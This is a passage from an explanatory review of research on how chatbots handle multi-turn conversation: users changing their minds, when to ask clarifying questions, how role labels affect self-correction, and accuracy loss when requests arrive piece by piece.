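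GPT-3.5's majority answer over five runs was the updated one in 73% of the implicit cases and 80% of the explicit ones. GPT-4 scored 67% and 76%. Wording made a large difference when the correction was short. GPT-3.5 was right only 51% of the time after a bare "In fact, park", but 77% of the time after a short correction that named the mistake. In the explicit dialogues, Chen and Huang also added a sentence in which the assistant confirmed that it had updated its memory, so either the explicit wording or this confirmation may explain the higher scores.

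Some apparent errors may be reasonable readings. A tourist who asks for a college and then says "In fact, can you also help me find a park?" might want both. When the researchers swapped the two requests, so that the original came last, GPT-3.5 gave the later request 85% of the time. If it had simply followed the most recent request, it would have scored the same in both orders.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and added a useful control. In one of its 414 tasks, the user is working out the cost of four bags and asks about changing the number to two. The user accepts the change in one version and rejects it in another. In the control, the user spends the same number of messages clarifying the original requirement. All versions reveal the task bit by bit, which keeps every score low. The table gives the average score for eight models.

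| What the user did partway through | Correct |
|---|---|
| Continued without interruption | 55.4% |
| Clarified a requirement, changing nothing | 51.0% |
| Proposed a change and accepted it | 49.9% |
| Proposed a change and rejected it | 47.4% |

A rejected change lowered the score by 8 points, even though it should leave the answer unchanged. About half of that drop also appears in the control, so it comes from the extra conversation. The remaining 3.6 points come from the mention of something the user didn't want. An accepted change lowered the score by only about 1 point more than clarification did.

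The wrong answers support this interpretation. When a model had solved the uninterrupted version but failed after a rejection, its answer contained the rejected detail about 60% of the time. After an accepted change, 31% of the new errors contained the old detail. Chen and colleagues call this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, meaning that the model treats whatever came up in the conversation as a current requirement. The harm also accumulated. In four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of clarification.

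The averages combine very different results from individual models. In the published scores, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lost about 19 points when a change was rejected, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 9. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 2 or 3. Gemini lost more when a change was accepted. On programming tasks, where the only change was a new name for a function, its accuracy fell from 99% to 44%.

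Replaced and withdrawn requests left in the history may hurt a model's performance even when it knows what the user finally wants. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as such requests accumulated. Telling the models exactly what the user wanted in the end improved scores, but they stayed below those for the same task in a single message. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also reports that both leading and open models do substantially worse when users add details, revise them or switch to another function. Its simulated users make only one such change per turn, which is tidier than real conversation.

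Training can recover some of the loss. Chen and colleagues gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a single message with the user's final requirements, and gave another copy, the student, the full dialogue. The student wrote an answer, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Across four models, average accuracy rose from 40% to 51%, compared with 47% after ordinary fine-tuning. For rejected changes, the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics after a rejection fell from 38% to 23%.

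### Topic, task or role

All of these experiments alter the history, but most provide no evidence about conversational roles. In Gupta and colleagues' histories, the user always sets a task and the assistant always carries it out, before and after the switch. Kawarada and colleagues vary the task, the kind of input and the form of the answer, but keep these roles. The studies of changed plans vary what the user wants. In the robot dialogues, the person has an object in mind and the robot has to find it, whichever turns the researchers remove.

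An older study, *Speaker Role Contextual Modeling for Language Understanding and Dialogue Policy Learning* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2017), comes closer. It used calls in which guides advised tourists about Singapore. After a guide recommends an attraction, a tourist asks, "what's the song in the sea?" Alone, this could be a question about music, but the tourist is asking about a laser show. The researchers trained small neural networks, of a kind that predates chatbots, to label what the tourist was doing in each utterance. The score, which balances missed labels against false ones, was 62.6 out of 100 without the earlier turns and 64.2 with them. It rose to 65.1 when the network processed the tourist's and the guide's earlier turns separately.

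So knowing who had said what helped a little. But the tourists were nearly always the seekers and the guides nearly always the providers, so the network may have learned how each group talks without learning anything about roles.

As an experiment, the two "Mercury" conversations have a similar flaw. The student asks about planets and the technician records chemicals, so topic and role change together. To separate them, a researcher would need two more histories, one in which a student asks about acetone and ethanol and one in which an astronomer dictates Venus and Saturn for an observing log. If role has its own effect, the chatbot should explain "Mercury" after either set of questions and record it as an entry after either list.

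The assistant's earlier replies would also have to match in length. Otherwise the model might write a short entry because its last two replies were short, much as GPT-4.1-mini's answers grew longer after mathematics questions. For example, if the assistant answered the student's "Venus" with "Second planet from the Sun" and the astronomer's with "Entry 1: Venus", the histories would differ mainly in what the two parties were doing.

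## Answering or asking when the meaning is in doubt

When the student typed "Mercury", the most likely reading had a probability of 0.88. An assistant that acts on that reading will usually be right, but it could also ask what the student meant. People deal with such doubts all the time, and they also let each other know when they have understood. The psychologist Herbert Clark called this grounding, which means establishing that both people understand each other well enough to go on.

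### The acts of grounding

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, drew up a list of acts that people and chatbots use for grounding. Four of them could occur in the technician's conversation:

- An acknowledgement signals understanding, often by repeating part of a message. "Entry 1: acetone." does this.
- A clarification settles a doubt, as when the assistant asks "Metallic mercury or a mercury salt?"
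- A repair corrects a misunderstanding: "I meant the metal, not the planet."
- A follow-up asks for more about something already understood: "How should I store it?"

A user whose request has failed can also rephrase it, or give up and start a new conversation. When the meaning of a request is unclear, chatbots often over-respond, giving more than the user asked for. For example, an assistant might answer "Mercury" with one paragraph on the planet and another on the metal.

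### How often chatbots ask

Shaikh and colleagues counted these acts in 55,344 English conversations with OpenAI's models from WildChat, 13,100 with Microsoft's Bing Chat, and 490 from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns. On 108 messages that three of the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored an average of 0.75 out of 1 across the acts, but 0.67 on clarifications, of which there were only seven.

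In the chatbot conversations, users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-ups as the models. The models over-responded in 45% of their turns.

According to the paper's summary, models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. But this compares assistants with users, who have different roles in the conversation. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. Unlike the chatbots, they over-responded in just 5% of turns, and their users asked only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as they did. Their users also had less to correct, with repairs and reworded requests making up about 7% of user turns, compared with about 23% with chatbots, though the tasks differed too.

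Early misunderstandings predicted later ones. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% if the user's previous turn had signalled one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but a hard task or a demanding user could also cause both.

The team then built a test, Rifts, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from a user's message alone, what the user would do next, and kept the messages with the most confident predictions. The chatbot should ask a clarifying question if the user was likely to repair or clarify, ask a follow-up question if the user was likely to follow up, and otherwise just answer.

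Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%. Choosing among the three actions at random would be expected to score 33%, and never asking a question would have scored 24%. The models were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on 2% of the rest.

Some of the test's labels are debatable. "I need to remove a heart" can't be answered usefully without context, but the test also labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question, although a general answer would be useful. The team raised a small Llama model's score to 54% by telling it to ask a clarifying question whenever a predictor indicated likely trouble. Since the team had used a similar predictor to choose the test messages, this gain probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use.

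### When a question is worth asking

A low rate of questions doesn't prove that chatbots ask too little, because many messages are clear enough. Let $p$ be the probability of the best reading, $L$ the loss from a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of asking, which includes the user's time. Acting on the best reading has an expected loss of $(1-p) \times L$. Asking costs $c$, and if the reply removes the doubt there is no further loss. The assistant should therefore ask when

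$$(1 - p) \times L > c$$

Suppose $L$ is 5 and $c$ is 0.5, so that a question is worthwhile whenever $p$ is below 0.9. After the student's history, $1-p$ is 0.116 and the expected loss is 0.58, so the assistant should ask. After the technician's history, $1-p$ is 0.043 and the expected loss is 0.21, so it should record the entry. The student's case is close, and in real life a stray list entry would do a student very little harm. The risk of a wrong guess about a medicine could justify a question even when $p$ is 0.99.

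Treating the choice between acting and asking as a decision under uncertainty predates chatbots based on language models. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) credits the idea to Paek and Horvitz (2000). Its experiment uses shopping dialogues in which a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" with several jackets in view. The assistant earns 1 point for picking the right item, loses 1 for picking a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. With two equally likely jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right jacket earns 0.9. But about two thirds of the original training examples need no question.

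Clarifying questions don't always remove the doubt. If a question is expected to raise the probability of the best reading from $p$ to $p'$, it is worth asking when $(p' - p) \times L > c$, where $L$ is the loss from answering the wrong reading and $c$ is the burden of asking. "Could you tell me more?" may leave $p'$ close to $p$, so it may not be worth asking even when the doubt is serious.

The assistant can also state its assumption and go ahead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write long research reports, counts this separately from asking and from failing to notice the ambiguity. A stated assumption saves the user a turn and makes a wrong guess easier to spot, which reduces $L$. It helps less if the user sees it only after waiting for a long report.

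### Tests with simulated users

Chat logs rarely show what the user meant. Newer tests therefore fix the meaning in advance and use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Please tell me about the seal", with six types of simulated user to make 6,120 dialogues. At each turn, the tested model should either ask a clarifying question or answer. After its first question, it should answer if the user replies precisely or refuses to clarify, and ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

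The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the second turn for four of the ten models.

| Model | Precise user | Vague user | Contradictory user | User who refuses | All six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 35.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 14.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 40.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 |

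Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. That fits the small Qwen model, but Claude and Gemini mostly erred by continuing to question users who had already given a precise answer or had declined to give one.

The paper also reports that accuracy falls sharply as dialogues go on. GPT-4.1's, for example, falls from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second. This seems to be partly due to how correct answers were counted. The paper's table shows that GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time on the second turn alone, and 78% multiplied by 72% is about 56%. For all ten models, the lower figure is within one point of the product of the two turns' accuracies, as if a dialogue counted as correct only when both choices were right.

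AskBench, from *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026), also checks the final answer. Its 800 dialogues start from existing exam and reasoning questions. In half of them, the researchers removed or blurred details, so that one question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain became a question about "a patient" with chest pain. In the other half, they added a confident false claim. The simulated user supplies a missing detail only if the model asks for it, and the model must answer by the third turn.

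Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each obtained every missing detail before answering in only 12% of cases. They still got 57% and 50% of the answers right, so many missing details were either unnecessary or easy to guess. They did much better with false claims, correcting all of them in 75% and 60% of cases. False claims appear in the message, but a model has to infer that a detail is missing.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests models from 2026 with scoring that resembles the decision rule. A model earns 1 point for finding the intended meaning and loses points for the amount of text it writes and for unhelpful questions. All the requests are visibly ambiguous.

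| Model | Found the meaning | Questioning turns per dialogue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.2% | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 71.7% | 1.45 | 0.48 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |

K2-V2 almost never asked and usually missed the meaning. K2-Think V2 asked about four times per dialogue and did no better than models that asked once. But most of its enormous loss came from the length of its text, so its questions did less harm than the score suggests. Although Gemini had a higher success rate, its extra questions and text offset this, leaving it level with the older GPT-4.1.

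### Why chatbots guess

Chatbots can guess at what a question means even when they are able to recognise that it is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which film the user means. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When the models had to answer the questions, the one that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of its replies to ambiguous questions.

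Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of this apparent awareness is a tendency to say yes. The answering task also included an instruction to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions. Still, a failure to notice ambiguity can't explain a gap this large.

Su and Cardie blame training for the habit of answering instead of asking. If the people who rate replies prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, the model learns to answer, even when it could report doubts if asked. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that rating a single reply gives a question no credit for the better answer it makes possible. Neither pair tested whether training caused the habit. Other researchers have got models to ask more by changing the reward, which shows that rewards can control the habit but not that they created it.

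The assistant's conversational role may also lead it to answer rather than ask, because in most of its training examples it is expected to provide information. This explanation fits the human assistants in MultiWOZ, who clarified as rarely as the chatbots. But the librarians asked more questions than the people they were helping, so the role alone can't be the cause. None of these studies tested the explanation by changing the assistant's role while keeping the model and the ambiguous message the same.

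### When people guess and the model asks

People don't always ask either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from a building task in the video game Minecraft. An architect, who can see the target structure, gives instructions to a builder, who places the blocks. They gave language models the same dialogues up to an unclear instruction and compared the models' replies with what the human builders had done.

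In 16 places, an expression could refer to more than one thing in the game world, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends. The human builders never asked about them. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question in five cases, and smaller models did so in up to three. In another dialogue, a builder took "the previous one" to mean the wrong block and had to redo the work. At the same point, a model asked which of two readings the architect meant.

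This reversal is partly because the models were told that the builder "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear, while the people had no such rule. The people did ask 182 clarifying questions, but mostly about missing task details, such as "what color blocks?" They also often placed the blocks and then asked "like that?"

The decision rule's $L$ is small in this game because the architect sees a mistake at once and the builder can move a block in seconds. Guessing and then checking therefore often takes less work than asking first. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether the models' questions would have saved any work, so their results don't show that the models behaved better than the people. However, a chatbot that copied the builders would be a poor guide in a task where mistakes stay hidden.

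### Teaching models to ask

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ask, but that doesn't tell it when a question is useful. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training favours those with higher rewards. One part of their reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The other measures how much the user's reply increases the log-probability of the correct answer. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, this part of the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the reply changes nothing, it is 0.

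Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by rewarding questions that targeted missing details and penalising early answers. On AskBench's questions with missing details, its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%, and it obtained every missing detail in 68% of cases, up from 21%. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and scored the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. A second version, trained on false claims, asked at least one unnecessary question in 46% of the false-claim dialogues.

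The training also made the model question clear requests. In a separate test of such requests, the original Qwen model answered all of them directly, while the trained model answered only 62.5%. (The test probably had just eight requests, since the published rates are all multiples of one eighth.) The training used only deliberately damaged requests, for which asking was always the right first step.

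Khebour and Krishnaswamy separate the decision to ask or answer from the writing. A language model drafts both a question and an answer, and a small trained component estimates which will bring the higher reward and sends that one. The component learns from examples that need no question and from examples that need several. They report that it chose the best number of questions more consistently than standard reinforcement learning. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards questions for how much usefulness they restore to the final result, and reports that the skill carried over from simulated users to real ones.

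Too many questions can also make the final answer worse. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares several strategies on the collection of ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie used. The strategy that relied most on clarification lengthened conversations from an average of 1.9 turns to 4.2 and reduced wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But it also lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 59.8%, and many of the added questions were repetitive or irrelevant.

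## How role labels change the treatment of the same words

Role labels are easier to change in an experiment than conversational roles. A researcher can move a sentence from the assistant's side of the history into a user message without changing its wording. If the model then behaves differently, the cause is the label or something that changed along with it.

### One wrong sum under several labels

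Language models often correct a mistake in someone else's text but miss the same mistake in their own reasoning. They may be bad at checking their own work, or they may treat text differently when it carries their own label. *The Self-Correction Illusion* tests this with a false step such as "5 × 16 = 96", where the right answer is 80. The researchers inserted the step into a model's reasoning and kept only the problems where the model carried on for two turns without objecting. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, name any wrong result and correct it. The five conditions differed in what came just before this request:

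- Audit only: nothing new, so "5 × 16 = 96" appeared only in the model's reasoning.
- User with "Wait": a user message that read "Wait, 5 × 16 = 96".
- User: a user message that contained only "5 × 16 = 96".
- Tool: the same sum as the output of a calculator.
- Memory: the same sum in a system message, inside tags with the word "memory".

The table shows how often each model explicitly identified the false step as wrong. Each row covers 30 problems, and another language model judged the replies.

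| Model and task | Audit only | User with "Wait" | User | Tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 40% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 57% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 60% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 67% | 73% | 73% | 67% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-12B, arithmetic | 30% | 93% | 97% | – | 97% |
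| Phi-4-14B, arithmetic | 20% | 87% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, arithmetic | 53% | 57% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 83% | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 70% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 60% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice puzzles | 67% | 77% | 73% | 83% | 80% |

At least one new label raised the rate significantly in ten of the twelve rows, or nine after a correction for the number of comparisons. The two exceptions started at 77% and 67%, which left less room to improve. (Gemma's template has no tool label and turns a system message into a user message, so its last column repeats the "User" condition.)

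All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and some models do not have the weakness. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning before it answers, flagged the error in all 57 trials. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers selected problems on which the model had already missed the error.

### Label, repetition or wording

Besides changing the label, the second copy of the sum repeats the claim and separates it from the surrounding reasoning. The researchers tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-72B's arithmetic problems.

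| How the second copy appeared | Error flagged |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 17% |
| In the model's own reasoning again | 23% |
| In square brackets, no new role label | 33% |
| After the word "NOTE", no new role label | 37% |
| In tags with the letter "x", no new role label | 40% |
| User message | 43% |
| System message, tags with a nonsense word | 30% |
| System message, tags with the word "note" | 50% |
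| System message, tags with the word "memory" | 70% |

Repetition alone made little difference. But a user message scored only one problem higher than the "x" tags, and a system message with a nonsense word did no better than brackets. The paper attributes the 30-point difference between the "x" tags and the "memory" tags to the role label, but the word inside the tags also changed. For this model, much of the gain seems to come from setting the claim apart and calling it a memory. The controls did not include Llama, which started at 0%, so we can't tell whether brackets would have had the same effect on it.

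Relabelling made the models name errors more often but didn't make their answers more accurate. In the audit-only condition, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama already reached the right final answer in 77% and 70% of the arithmetic problems, because they recalculated without mentioning the false step. None of the new labels changed these figures significantly. Three prompts that told Qwen2.5-72B to distrust its earlier reasoning got it to name the error only 3%, 0% and 23% of the time.

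The paper attributes this to training, which gives models far more practice in responding to user messages and tool outputs than in singling out a claim in their own reasoning and rejecting it. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it by varying the training.

The label also affected whether a false step ended up in the answer. On arithmetic problems it had solved correctly, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false step 83% of the time when the step appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3% of the time when the same step came from a user, a tool or the memory. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not check it raised the rate to 70%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* also cites a study by Pan and colleagues (2026), in which most chat models trusted a user's claim over an assistant's claim about the same thing. The results need not conflict, since a model can check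 arithmetic such as 5 × 16 itself instead of relying on the source.

A model can fail to answer when every message in its history has the assistant label. *The Turn-Taking Assumption*, by Østerbye, reports an informal test from December 2025 in which 28 models received three messages: "aaa is 2", "bbb is 3" and a request for the sum. When all three were labelled as the assistant's, the models gave 0 correct answers in 196 attempts and repeated the last message instead. Adding a user message containing only "?" raised the number of correct answers to 182. Language models wrote the paper's text, the task is trivial, and many chat interfaces do not support a request that ends with an assistant message. Still, the question mark gave the models a user turn to answer without adding any information about the sum.

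### Whether models mark their own messages

Because a model's replies do not show how it represents the difference between its own text and a user's, *The Self-Correction Illusion* examined activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. A simple classifier that used activations from Qwen2.5-72B's final layer predicted which errors the model would flag only as well as always guessing the more common outcome.

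In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations separate its own messages from everyone else's. They presented each of 150 neutral descriptions as an assistant, user and system message. The text did not have to come from the model under test, so the experiment concerns the effect of the label rather than the model's ability to recognise its own style.

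For each text, let $D_{US}$ be the distance between the activations for the user and system versions, and let $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ be the distances from the assistant version to each of them. The team calculated

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

If the three versions are equally far apart, $R_A$ is 1. After the first layer of Qwen3.8-27B, it was 0.26, so the assistant version was nearly four times as far from the other two as they were from each other. The team calculated the same ratio for the other two labels. They counted a layer as marking the model's own messages if $R_A$ was the lowest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the test texts. They counted a model as having this mark if at least one layer after the first third of its layers met that threshold.

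Thirteen of the 25 open models have the mark. The other twelve still receive the role labels and can respond to them, but their activations separate the assistant's messages from a user's no more than they separate a user's from the system's. Size does not explain the difference well, because two models with 9 billion parameters have the mark in every layer and five with 27 to 36 billion have it in no layer. Qwen3.8-27B has the mark while two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture lack it, which suggests that the difference comes from training.

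The team also asked each model who had written the previous message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models passed this test, and all seven had the mark. If passing the test and having the mark were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. The test was easy to pass, though, because a model only had to answer "you" 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others.

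Li and colleagues edited the activations of six of the seven models to test whether the mark causes the recognition. When they replaced a small part of the activations for an assistant message with the values from the user version, the rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less. The opposite edit made all six models identify user messages as their own more often, though the size of the effect varied widely. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about a number in the message or an unrelated multiplication.

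In a guessing game, one message said that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if this was an assistant message and make a guess if it was a user message. Two of the six models did not distinguish the cases. In the other four, editing the mark shifted the model towards the role that the edited label implied, even though nobody had asked who wrote the message.

Formatting may be part of how the model recognises its own messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block in earlier assistant messages, and removing this block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. Without the block, the model still recognised 63% of its messages when it could reason before answering.

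Two models appear in both studies. gpt-oss-20B, which recognises its own messages, flagged 77% of the false steps in the audit-only condition. Phi-4, which has the mark but failed the recognition test, flagged 20%. This is consistent with a link between recognising one's own messages and correcting them, but two models are far too few to establish one.

### Where facts from each speaker go

A chatbot also has to keep track of who stated which facts. In an experiment in *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations, to identify the characters' traits later in the conversation. The probes could find the same trait using any of several patterns, or slots.

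One slot held the trait of the current character, and another held the trait of the previous character. A third held the traits of earlier characters that the current speaker had described, so its contents changed when the turn passed between the user and the assistant. The model therefore had no permanent slot for what the user said or what the assistant said.

A character the user described remained readable further into the conversation than the characters the assistant described immediately before and after it. This could be one reason why a user's statements have more influence, but it is a single comparison.

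A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In other tests with a plain list of characters, Bogdan and Lindsey altered the copy of a character's trait in the previous-character slot. This had almost no effect on whether the model reported that someone in the list had the trait. They didn't run this test on the slot for a speaker's older characters, so whether that slot affects replies is unknown.

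### Matching one speaker's style

People tend to adopt the style of the person they are talking to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested 16 Gemma and Llama models on dialogues from language-learning material, film scripts and radio interviews. The model took over one speaker's part from the sixth turn onwards. The researchers compared its turns with the other speaker's on length, function words such as "the" and "and", proper names, and the share of new words. For length, the score is

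$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two turns. A 10-word reply to a 15-word message scores 0.8, and equal lengths score 1.

The models' replies usually matched the preceding turn better than a random line from the same collection did, but they often matched it too closely. In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the models matched the other speaker's length significantly more closely than the original human had, and in 38 they reused significantly more words. Models with chat training generally adapted less than base models, except that they repeated too many names.

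Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first turn with all five turns before it to see whether the models distinguished the speakers. On most measures, the model's turn was closer to the earlier turns of the speaker it had replaced than to those of the other speaker. The same was true of the human's original turn. The models were therefore continuing one person's style as well as adapting to the other's.

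This experiment kept each speaker's words together with their label, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Even without a label, a model could easily continue the lines of a radio host who asks short questions. The models also had a particular person to imitate, unlike a chatbot talking to a new user.

### The same problem alone and in a dialogue

Developers often give a chatbot a job in its instructions as well as a role label. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) compares how well eight models solve the same problems with and without the job of travel assistant. Its benchmark, BOULDER, has 100 problems for each of eight tasks, such as working out a hotel bill or finding the last train that arrives before sunset. In the isolated version, one prompt contains the data and the question. In the dialogue version, the same data arrive as search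 results partway through a conversation with a traveller.

Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just above 0.70 because it often wrote code instead of an answer. Scores were substantially lower in the dialogue. They generally dropped most for small models, but the drop was also significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models usually worked step by step on the isolated problems, but in the dialogue they often gave an answer first and justified it afterwards. Among the wrong answers, Qwen3-4B recommended a train that left at 21:39 to a traveller who wanted to arrive before sunset at 21:18. DeepSeek V3.2 asked which hotel the traveller was staying at, although that was already in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash said it could not calculate the distance between two places, even though it had their coordinates.

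The researchers then changed one feature at a time. To test the role, they added two sentences to the isolated problems, one describing the model as a Cambridge travel assistant and the other asking for a friendly, polite and helpful tone. Scores fell significantly for half of the models. The replies also tended to get shorter, so the models may have done worse because they wrote out less of their working. Either the role or the tone could have caused the drop, since the researchers added them together.

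Asking the travel assistant to take more time over reasoning problems helped some models, but a large gap remained and the replies did not get longer. Models that reason separately before answering might avoid the problem, but Kartáč and colleagues considered them too slow and expensive for this kind of service. Removing the search and booking tools also often improved scores, perhaps because it shortened the input.

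The number of turns had the clearest effect. Scores fell when the researchers added a few turns of conversation to the isolated problems, and rose when they merged all the traveller's requests into a single message. The instructions in the merged version still described a travel assistant, so the role alone cannot explain the lower scores.

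## Requests that arrive over several turns

Kartáč and colleagues' travel assistants did better when all of the traveller's requests came in one message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had already studied this effect on a much larger scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. When they split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them turn by turn, scores fell by 39% on average. Later studies found the same problem in newer models, but researchers disagree about its cause.

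### How the test works

One of the requests is a school maths problem. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will he need to get 60 for a fight with his sister? The researchers split this into five pieces, called shards:

- the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight
- the fact that the fight is with his sister
- the 20 snowballs an hour
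- the target of 60
- the melting

The opening shard always gives the overall goal, and the others can come in any order. GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them. They also joined each request's shards back into one message and dropped the request if this lowered the score by more than a fifth.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its instructions describe a lazy person in a hurry who reveals at most one shard per turn and never asks questions. If the assistant asks a question, the user replies with the shard that answers it, or says something like "I don't know" if no shard does. Nobody tells the assistant that more details are coming.

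Whenever the assistant gives a complete answer, the software scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out. An assistant that has been told everything except the melting could reasonably answer "three hours". It has to revise that answer when the last shard reveals the melting, because Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour, gains only 12, and needs five hours. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that the best answer in a conversation counts, so the early mistake doesn't lower the score if a later answer is right.

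### Fifteen models on six tasks

The main experiment had three conditions. In the full condition, the model received the original request in one message. In the concatenated condition, it received all the shards in one message as a list. In the sharded condition, it received them over several turns. A drop in performance from full to concatenated comes from the rewording, and a further drop from concatenated to sharded comes from spreading the request over a conversation.

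The 15 models included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller ones. Each handled every request ten times per condition, making more than 200,000 conversations in total. The table shows the published scores, out of 100, averaged over the models. The summary row covers 13 models.

| What the model had to produce | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
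| Python function | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database query | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Commands for other software | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Answer to a maths problem | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Caption for a table | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summary of about 20 documents | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Rewording did little harm outside the two programming tasks, though the researchers had already removed requests that it badly affected. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same three conditions to systems that look up documents before answering, and for some of them, much of the loss came from the rewording.

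Every model scored lower on every task in the sharded condition, except Command-A, whose caption score rose from 27.7 to 27.9. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores. The losses were no smaller for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when a request was split into just two pieces.

Scores didn't fall when the same two models received a German document to translate two sentences at a time. The models could translate each pair without changing their earlier work, whereas a new condition can change an entire database query.

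The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%, but the caption of its opening figure gives 35%. The results support 39%. Laban and colleagues divided the sharded score by the full score for each model and task, and these ratios averaged 61%. The caption gives no source for the 35%, which may be left over from an earlier draft, since the caption in the conference version gives 39%. The average score does fall by 35 percentage points on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, but the caption refers to all six tasks.

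### Aptitude and unreliability

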